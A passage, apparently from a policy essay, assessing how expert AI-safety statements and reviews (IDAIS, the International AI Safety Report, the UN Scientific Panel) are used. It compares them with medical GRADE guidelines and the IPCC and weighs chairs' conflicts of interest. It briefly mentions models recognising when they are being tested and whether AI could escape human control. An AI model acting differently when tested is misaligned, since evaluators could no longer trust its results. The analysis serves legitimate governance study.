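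The closest the United States has come to requiring outside testing is an executive order of June 2026, which invites developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. Brookings points out that the order does not mention testing and puts the Treasury and security agencies in charge, while the government's standards body is only consulted. That body's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with five leading developers, but it is unclear whether the order connects to them. Nothing in Brookings' account suggests that the order came from any of the expert documents.

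The UN Panel presented its *Preliminary Report* in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to all 193 member states. Some participants in the Brookings discussion thought the report had helped to widen the UN's agenda beyond building countries' capacity to include safety and security. Others thought the talks had been abstract and the way forward unclear. The Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

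António Guterres has made the clearest use of the Panel's work. He told governments at the launch not to wait. He also said, "We can no longer say we did not know," according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that he went further in November, asking countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight.

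Guterres turned a description into a demand with a deadline, which none of the IDAIS signatories had done. He had been calling for global rules on AI before the Panel existed, but the Panel gave him an occasion to make the demand and a body of scientists to cite. Someone like him, with a public office and no duty to be neutral, may have to turn a finding into a demand before governments have anything to accept or refuse.

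### How people have used the calls for action

The demand that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety is the easiest to check, and companies seem furthest from meeting it. No leading developer appears to publish the share it spends on safety, and companies could define safety research in very different ways, so outsiders can't be certain how far short they fall. In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known comparable promise, to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superhuman AI. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later.

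Even people sympathetic to the demand have asked for less. One speaker at a Shanghai forum held by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, suggested 10%. A company could conceivably agree to 10%, but that figure is no better justified than the higher one.

If-then commitments seem to be the main success of the prescriptive texts. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI developers from several countries promised to publish frameworks describing how they would manage the risks of their most capable models. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires the company to stop developing a model that reaches the framework's highest danger level until specified safeguards are in place.

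The *Science* paper is unlikely to have caused this, because it came out on 20 May 2024, one day before the summit opened, and the companies must have agreed on most of the wording by then. A preprint had been public since October 2023, but Anthropic had adopted its policy a month before that. The paper helped to spread an idea that was already in use, and it may have made it easier for governments to take up that idea.

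Companies have also adopted the demand only in part, largely without the independent scrutiny proposed in the *Science* paper. The 12 frameworks, all from companies outside China, differ in which dangers they cover and what triggers a response. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes compliance with the Seoul promises as patchy worldwide and reports that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory had published its own risk strategy by then.

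Red lines have had less effect. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 *Report* that the idea appears in public statements and some legal prohibitions, but that experts have found it hard to agree on the lines and to enforce them. Some company thresholds, particularly those on weapons and cyberattacks, resemble the Beijing list. But company thresholds usually trigger extra safeguards, whereas the Beijing signatories wanted no system to cross their lines. The *Global Call* asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, and they have not agreed on any. Guterres made his appeal in November, about five weeks before that deadline.

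The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Action Plan followed the Shanghai statement, but the statement is very unlikely to have shaped it, because only days separated the two. Concordia AI reports that the plan contained detailed safety proposals and was released at the World AI Conference, which opened a day after the scientists finished. The statement may have encouraged Chinese officials who already wanted such proposals.

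In February 2025, sixteen months after the Oxford signatories called for independent audits, Casper and colleagues checked whether seven jurisdictions required independent risk assessment. They found partial requirements in China, the European Union and South Korea, and none in Brazil, Canada, Britain or the United States. Governments have done more to prepare for outside testing. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that a network of such institutes has completed its first guidance on good practice, which is meant to support outside evaluators. The Venice signatories had asked states to fund these institutes properly, but the institutes predate the statement.

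The prescriptive texts have therefore done best where companies could adopt a measure voluntarily and write the details themselves, partly because such measures cost them little. Since companies write the details, a record of "adoption" can overstate how much of the original demand they have met.

### Which goes out of date faster?

Findings about what AI can do go out of date fastest. In the 2026 edition, which covers evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. A year earlier the figure had been under ten minutes. The UN Panel's members cite an estimate that the length of such tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, half an hour in December 2025 would have grown to between about 100 minutes and four hours by December 2026.

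Test scores go out of date just as quickly. According to the UN Panel's members, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The same problem affects a more important judgement in the 2026 *Report*, that current systems lack the capabilities to escape everyone's control. An official who relies on that judgement at the end of 2026 is using an assessment of models that developers have since replaced.

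Findings about the limits of testing have lasted much longer than findings about current capabilities. The 2024 warning in *Science* that tests cannot reliably rule out dangerous capabilities still holds, and the problem has become more serious now that some models can recognise when they are being tested. Officials drafting a law that will take years to pass should therefore base it on findings like these, and leave current capabilities to annexes or guidance that a regulator can update.

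Most demands go out of date slowly because they rest largely on goals and on judgements about who can be trusted, which change less than AI systems do. Governments could adopt the Oxford signatories' call for audits today without altering it. Demands that rest on an assumption about capabilities go out of date faster. The Beijing line against autonomous cyberattacks, for example, depended on developers still being able to prevent AI systems from gaining the ability to carry them out, which the London signatories no longer seemed to expect. A demand can also go out of date because it has been met. Once most leading companies have published if-then commitments, asking for them is of little use, and the question becomes who checks them.

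The evidence reviews do make it easier to tell what is out of date. Bengio and colleagues state when their evidence ends, and the UN Panel has to report every year and plans shorter briefs in between. The IDAIS signatories have never explained whether a new statement replaces the earlier ones, so an official reading the London statement cannot tell whether its signatories still want a third of research budgets to go to safety.

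## Can one process give both evidence and advice?

An official who wants both evidence and advice about AI has to read two sets of documents and work out how they fit together. Doctors rarely have this problem, because the panel that writes a clinical guideline usually reviews the research and recommends treatments in the same document. Climate scientists describe what different policies would achieve but leave the choice to governments.

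Medicine shows that one process can give both evidence and advice if its members label which is which, although they don't always follow their own labels. This method is harder to copy for AI, where the people who would pay for a precaution are often not the people it protects.

### How medicine rates evidence and advice

Many guideline panels, including those of the World Health Organization (WHO), use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system that an international group of researchers began developing in 2000. These panels give each recommendation two ratings. The *certainty of the evidence* can be high, moderate, low or very low. The *strength of the recommendation* can be strong or weak, though many panels now say "conditional" instead of "weak".

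The panel starts by rating evidence from randomised trials as high certainty and evidence from observational studies as low. It lowers the rating if the studies have serious flaws, contradict one another, are too small to give a precise result, or studied different patients from those the guideline covers. It also lowers the rating if researchers probably left unfavourable results unpublished. It can raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when the effect is very large.

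The strength of the recommendation depends partly on this certainty, but also on the balance of benefits and harms, how much patients care about each, and cost. A strong recommendation means the panel expects nearly all well-informed patients to want the treatment. A weak one means it expects many to refuse, so the doctor should discuss the treatment with each patient.

In 2006 the WHO asked a panel to advise doctors on H5N1 avian flu, which had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Nobody had run a trial of any drug in H5N1 patients. The panel had trials of the antiviral drug oseltamivir against seasonal flu, some laboratory and animal studies, and reports on small numbers of H5N1 cases. It rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, but still strongly recommended that doctors give oseltamivir as soon as possible to anyone with a confirmed or strongly suspected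 infection.

The panel explained how it got from one rating to the other. It put a high value on preventing deaths from such a lethal disease and a relatively low value on avoiding side effects, drug resistance and cost. A doctor who disagreed could see which judgement to dispute.

The Oxford signatories called for independent audits of AI developers in much the same situation, where the possible harm was severe and there was little direct evidence that the remedy worked. Using GRADE, they could have strongly recommended audits while stating that the evidence for them was of very low certainty and that they cared much more about avoiding disaster than about avoiding delay and expense. Someone who cared more about speed could then have rejected the recommendation without disputing the evidence.

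GRADE's developers discourage strong recommendations based on weak evidence, but they allow five exceptions, two of which are relevant to AI. A panel may strongly recommend a treatment in a life-threatening situation if weak evidence suggests it could save lives, as in the H5N1 case. A panel may also strongly advise against a treatment if weak evidence suggests it could cause catastrophic harm. The *Science* paper's argument for early preparation resembles both exceptions.

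Panels use this freedom more often than they should. Alexander and colleagues (2014) studied 43 WHO guidelines that used GRADE and contained 456 recommendations. Of the 289 strong recommendations, 160 (55%) rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. Their follow-up study found that many of these did not fit the exceptions GRADE allows. Panels may fear that health ministries and funders will ignore anything labelled "conditional". AI experts who want governments to act have the same reason to sound surer than they are.

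But Alexander and colleagues could find the problem only because the panels had published both ratings. Nobody could run the same count on the IDAIS statements, because the signatories have never rated the evidence behind them.

Bommasani mentions GRADE as an example of a more mature way to decide which evidence is good enough for policy. AI researchers could adopt its certainty ratings fairly easily, though most findings about future systems would start at low or very low. Rating the strength of a recommendation would be harder. A patient who takes oseltamivir both bears the side effects and gets the benefit. With AI audits, developers bear most of the cost and the public gets most of the benefit, so there is no single "well-informed patient" whose choice the panel can try to predict. Public health panels face the same problem when they recommend a tax or a ban, and GRADE has a version for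 them in which the panel considers who gains, who loses and whether the measure is acceptable to those affected.

### How the climate panel stops at options

According to Bommasani, the 1988 mandate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) called for "a comprehensive review and recommendations" on the science, the effects of climate change and possible responses. IPCC scientists now describe their work as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. They come closest to advice when they compare ways of cutting emissions. In 2022, for example, they estimated that measures costing $100 or less per tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, could halve global emissions by 2030 compared with 2019, but they did not say that anyone should take those measures.

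The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming shows how specific such a document can be. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments had promised to pursue efforts to keep warming to that level, and they then invited the IPCC to study it. The scientists found that, to stay at or close to 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. None of the IDAIS demands has both a number and a date like this. The IPCC's scientists could give both without prescribing anything because governments had already chosen the goal. (Many newspapers still turned the 2030 figure into a warning that the world had twelve years left to avoid catastrophe.)

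Governments have not set any comparable goal for AI, so the *International AI Safety Report* cannot describe what developers would have to do to meet one. It could do so if governments agreed, for example, on the highest acceptable risk that a new model would help someone make a biological weapon.

Governments also approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers. Scientists draft the full report and the summary, and experts and governments comment on the drafts. Delegates then meet the scientists, usually for about a week, and go through the summary line by line until nobody objects. As Bommasani explains, the scientists can veto a change that does not reflect the science. But delegates can still remove material, as they did in Berlin in 2014, when they cut figures that grouped countries by income from the summary on reducing emissions. Some governments feared the figures would be used against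 them in climate negotiations. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

In return, governments that have approved a sentence find it hard to dispute later. Bommasani writes that negotiators should not reopen the summary's content, which gives it a "perceived binding force". Nothing in either AI review has this status.

The IPCC process is slow. Pouget and colleagues put a full cycle at five to seven years. An assessment of AI published now on that schedule would have begun between 2019 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Approval has also become harder as climate change has become more political, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026).

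### Does consensus hide the extremes?

The best-known criticism of the IPCC's method is *The Limits of Consensus*, which Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues published in *Science* in 2007. They thought consensus had been valuable for persuading governments that people were changing the climate. But they argued that governments, once persuaded, also needed to hear about extreme possibilities, which a search for consensus tends to play down or leave out.

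Their main example was the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out any future speeding-up of the ice flowing from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because the models of the time could not represent it well. So the highest figure was low partly because scientists had no agreed way to calculate a higher one, even though they had not ruled one out. Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted the IPCC to give more weight to evidence from outside the models, such as observations and records of past climates, and to describe disagreement more fully.

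Susan Solomon and others who had worked on the 2007 report replied in *Science* that it had explained all this. Its summary did state that larger rises were possible and that scientists understood the ice too poorly to give an upper limit. But an engineer designing a sea wall needs a number, and the summary gave only the lower one.

The IPCC handled the problem better 14 years later. Its 2021 report gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 if emissions were very high, and added that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres. A consensus report can therefore include extremes if its writers state them separately and give them their own numbers.

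Resilience, a website on environmental issues, quotes the economist Nicholas Stern as saying that the IPCC's fifth assessment reported on research that had "systematically and grossly underestimated the risks". If Stern is right, the IPCC fairly summarised research that was itself too cautious, and changing the consensus procedure would not fix that. Pouget and colleagues mention another criticism, that political compromise made the IPCC's predictions too optimistic.

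Governments cannot edit the AI reviews, so the reviews avoid this last problem, but they still face the other two. Bommasani points out that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a search for agreement is likely to reduce a report's coverage of them. Maria Ressa acknowledged this when she called the UN Panel's findings the floor of its members' concern. Readers can correct for this only if the report also indicates how concerned the most worried members are, for example by stating how many thought an extreme outcome plausible and why.

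### The Singapore Consensus: advice for researchers

The Singapore Consensus gives advice only about what to study. The 2025 edition, which came out of a conference that April, sorted research problems into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. For the July 2026 edition, the contributors added *societal resilience*, which means preparing society for failures and misuse. They explain that the growing number of incidents shows that prevention is not enough.

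*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also has a new note for policymakers, which groups the research priorities under seven subjects that a ministry might be responsible for. The table shows six of these subjects, each with a question that the research would leave open.

| Policy area | Example of a research priority | What a government would still have to decide |
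|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Harder tests of AI's ability to attack computer systems | Whether developers may release a model that does well on them |
| Biological and chemical security | Studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker, with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk | What happens when a model crosses a threshold |
| Child safety | Reliable ways to remove a model's ability to make fake nude images | Whether to ban models that keep it |
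| Mental health | Real-world trials with gradual release, as for medicines | Who approves each stage |
| Open-weight models | Tests of what a model can do after someone retrains it to cause harm | Whether to restrict its release |
| Loss of control | Tests that work even when a model recognises them | How much safety work developers may hand over to AI |

This is useful to an official with a research budget, but less useful for setting priorities among the seven areas, because the note lists roughly 30 priorities without ranking them. An official who could fund only five would still have to decide which ones.

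Some of the research priorities are close to policy. The contributors include screening of commercial DNA orders, which the IDAIS London signatories had asked governments to require three months earlier. These positions differ, because a scientist could want better screening methods and still oppose a legal duty to use them. On child safety, the contributors write that the science is "comparatively mature" and that the main obstacles are standardisation and adoption, which means that more research is not what this area needs most. A research agenda is poorly suited to making that point, because regulators and companies are the ones who could remove the obstacles, and the contributors do not tell them what to do.

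The executive summary goes a little further, saying that many recent incidents were preventable with existing methods and that better methods are not enough "without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". This is policy advice, but too general to require action from anyone in particular.

The 2026 edition also has a companion report for companies that build or use AI agents, with ten principles for managing the risks. *Least privilege*, for example, means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task, and *interruptibility* means that people can stop it. According to the report, the evidence behind the principles varies considerably. Some have established tools, while those for large groups of interacting agents are still being researched. Certainty ratings like GRADE's would suit this report well, since it already gives advice and only the evidence behind that advice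 is uneven.

Scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Ant Group contributed to the 2026 edition. The contributors' explanation is that each party loses little or no competitive advantage by agreeing on research and sharing much of it. That is probably right, so we can infer little from their agreement about whether the same companies would accept advice that required them to give up more.

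### A UN body that did both

The UN has already tried combining findings and recommendations. António Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared in September 2024. It describes gaps in how the world governs AI and recommends seven ways to fill them: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards, a network to help countries build expertise, a global fund, a framework for data, and a small AI office within the UN. The body's members gave this advice by majority consensus, so a member could support the report as a whole while rejecting parts of it.

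It worked unusually well. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), governments committed to the panel and the dialogue that same month, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025. No demand in the IDAIS statements has had such a direct result. But under these two recommendations, states only had to receive a report and attend a meeting. The fund would need money, and Fudan University still lists how to finance and run it among the open questions.

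When the new Panel met, Guterres told its members that the Advisory Body's work had been "policy-oriented" and that theirs was "scientific", according to a United Nations record. Readers do not always notice the difference. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (2026) describes a global AI fund as the Panel's "proposed response" to the concentration of AI, although the Advisory Body had recommended such a fund two years earlier and the Panel is not allowed to propose policies.

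### The co-chairs' personal message

Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa found another way to say more than their mandate allowed. When the Panel released its *Preliminary Report*, they also released a message in their own names. The United Nations press release gives the same web page for the report and the message.

*UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance, Investment* (Media Rights Agenda, 2026) and *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) quote parts of the message. The table shows these quotations next to the executive summary of the United Nations report.

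| Subject | Co-chairs' message | Panel's executive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the risks | "risks whose magnitude is grossly underestimated" | "considerable risks", which "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" |
| Control | Humans "do not control these systems" | Reliable methods of keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking" |
| Power | "Concentration of capability is becoming concentration of political power" | Concentration "could enable authoritarian capture" |
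| What AI is | "becoming a weapon and a tool of domination" | A technology with "enormous" potential benefits and serious risks |

None of these passages recommends a policy. The co-chairs differ from the Panel mainly in making stronger factual claims. They write "is" where the Panel writes "could", and they describe a lack of control where the Panel describes a lack of reliable methods. Their message adds what two members believe about the facts to what forty could agree on.

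This is a reasonable answer to Oppenheimer's criticism. Readers learn that the co-chairs are more worried than the consensus text suggests, and the other 38 members do not have to share the worry. The phrase "grossly underestimated" is still a problem, because it implies a comparison with a better estimate, which the co-chairs do not give in the passages quoted.

The two texts are also easy to confuse. Salvaggio calls the message the co-chairs' "introductory letter", as though it were part of the report. Media Rights Agenda attributes it to the co-chairs but quotes it within its account of the Panel's findings. According to the UN transcript of the launch, Ressa herself told reporters that "the report's framing" was that concentration of capability was becoming concentration of political power. The executive summary is more cautious. If the UN had published the message a week later on a different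 page, fewer people would have taken it for the Panel's view, but fewer would also have read it.

### Two bodies for two kinds of evidence

In 2024, Pouget and colleagues proposed that two bodies describe the evidence, rather than one describing evidence and the other giving advice. The UN would run a slow, broad process modelled on the IPCC, with governments closely involved so that they would accept the result. A separate organisation would publish a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI, and independent scientists would control the text. Pouget and colleagues thought that no single body could be quick, technically deep and acceptable to every government.

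Three hosts have been considered for the yearly report, and each has a weakness. Most countries have no AI safety institute, so a network of such institutes would leave them out. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has only 38 members, most of them rich countries. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body, often depends on funding for individual projects.

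Governments did nearly the opposite at the UN, creating a panel that works quickly, reports every year and does not need their approval. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the bloc wanted governments to have some link to the panel and more say over who joined it. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The *International AI Safety Report* has continued, so there are now two independent reviews and no government-approved one.

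The drawback described in the plan was real. The United States could decline to endorse the 2026 *Report* and vote against the Panel without contradicting anything it had agreed to. One remedy might be for the Global Dialogue to ask states each year to endorse a single page of the Panel's findings, without letting them change the report itself. States would argue about the page, and some would refuse to endorse it, but a refusal would at least show which finding they disputed.

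Pouget and colleagues say less about where advice should come from, but one of their examples, the Stern Review, suggests an answer. The British government commissioned this review of the economics of climate change, published in 2006. The UN drew on it because it was good, even though it was not an IPCC report. Stern started from the scientific consensus, added an economic argument for early action and put his own name to the result. A government could commission a similar review on AI, and readers who rejected the economics could still accept the science.

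### Could a conference settle what scientists recommend?

Bommasani (2025) proposes building the missing consensus at the NeurIPS conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. A standing working group would lead the effort throughout the year. A special track would publish papers that compare scientists' views or try to resolve conflicting results. The proposal also calls for debates on disputed questions at the conference and surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

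Bommasani starts with questions that depend heavily on technical knowledge. One is which tests of AI models are trustworthy. The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to test their models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", so regulators need to know what experts think that is. Another is which models a law should cover. The Biden administration's executive order on AI applied reporting rules to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some researchers defend such thresholds, others think they measure risk poorly, and others would accept them only if combined with something else.

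Under the proposal, scientists would agree on which tests work and how to estimate their cost, and legislators would decide how much of a burden to impose. This is close to GRADE's separation of the certainty of evidence from the strength of a recommendation, except that the scientists would rate only certainty. The proposal would also help fill a gap left by the Venice signatories, who wanted audits and safety cases but did not say which tests should count.

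Bommasani answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by pointing out that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people with different views of the danger can still agree on better measurement. The argument is convincing for tests but weaker for thresholds, where people disagree partly about which risks matter enough to justify covering smaller companies.

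Industry influence is a more serious difficulty. Bommasani concedes that NeurIPS depends extensively on funding from AI companies and that industry is well represented among its leaders and attendees, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers could manage this. Those rules mostly stop people from judging the work of colleagues and collaborators. A vote on which tests the law should require would affect every large developer, so a large share of attendees might have to recuse themselves. Surveys avoid part of the problem, since organisers could report the answers of company and university researchers separately.

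### One person in both roles

Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and, with Ressa, co-chairs the UN Panel. The panel is not allowed to recommend policies, but both of its leaders have publicly done so. Both supported the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* and signed a declaration from The Elders, a group of former world leaders, in which the signatories "reject claims that governments cannot or should not regulate AI". The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* (2025) also lists Bengio among the signatories of the call to ban superintelligence.

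In 2009 the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, said that he could not take a position as chair but that, as a human being, he fully supported campaigners who wanted a much lower limit on carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The next year he and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, to review the IPCC. The reviewers warned that straying into advocacy could only hurt the IPCC's credibility.

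Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested whether advocacy makes a scientist less credible by showing about 1,200 Americans a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. In some versions he reported a finding, and in others he called for action. Readers found him about equally credible in almost every version, and less so only when he argued for building more nuclear power plants. People may therefore object less to advocacy than to particular policies. But the study tested one post by one invented scientist, and its readers were not governments with something to lose. A government that dislikes a finding has a strong motive to look for policy statements the chair has signed.

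Bengio tries to keep the roles apart by saying which one he is speaking in. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: ‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’* (2026) reports that he spoke as a researcher, not as chair, when he argued that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest. Ressa did the same at the UN launch when she suggested that journalists should take the issue to the public if governments failed to act. The method has limits. When a Reuters reporter at that launch asked Bengio whether his point meant that poorer countries would need some broader initiative, he answered, "I didn't say it, but yeah."

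The campaigns have mostly relied on Yoshua Bengio's scientific reputation, not his role as chair of the *Report*. For example, the Global Call for AI Red Lines identified him in its press release as a Turing Award laureate, although he was already chairing the *Report*.

Salvaggio thinks Bengio's opinions have affected the reviews themselves. The Panel's members define AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", and Salvaggio argues that this wording leaves out the people who design them and reflects Bengio's concern with systems that act in unexpected ways. But Salvaggio's own comparison of definitions weakens the argument. The OECD's 2019 definition included the phrase "human-defined objectives", which the OECD removed in 2023, before the Panel existed. Diplomats and lawyers seem to have influenced the wording at least as much as Bengio did.

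There is also evidence against bias. The 2026 *Report* concludes that current systems lack the capabilities to escape everyone's control. The chair had the final say on the text and could have weakened that conclusion if he had wanted to alarm governments. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are much less worried than Bengio about catastrophe, were willing to work on both editions. Bias could still affect which subjects get a chapter and how long each chapter is.

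His signature on the superintelligence statement creates a more direct conflict. The ban it calls for would last at least until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe, and governments would probably ask one of the two bodies he leads whether that agreement existed. He would then be helping to judge whether a condition he had demanded was met.

Medicine has rules for this. When the American College of Chest Physicians revised its guidelines on blood clots in 2012, it put a specialist in research methods, without conflicts of interest, in charge of each chapter. It kept experts with important conflicts out of the final decisions on the affected recommendations. Conflicts included academic ones, such as having built one's research on a particular answer. An AI review could similarly have its chair step back from a finding that would trigger a measure the chair had publicly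 demanded.

Excluding everyone who has signed a demand would go too far. The reviews would lose Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao as well as Bengio, and people who have signed nothing may hold equally strong views that readers cannot see. Financial interests can be harder to see than opinions. Tucker and colleagues note that the Panel's members have not published individual declarations of interests, whereas the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database and the WHO discloses its experts' interests before they meet. Oweke counts four Panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported links between the Panel and people who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

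Bengio's signatures probably help the demands on balance and slightly harm the reviews. They show readers that someone who has spent three years reviewing the evidence thinks it justifies action, but they also give people who already distrust the demands a reason to distrust the reviews. The UN could easily reduce that harm when the members' terms end in 2029 by pairing a co-chair who has signed calls for regulation with one who has publicly opposed them.
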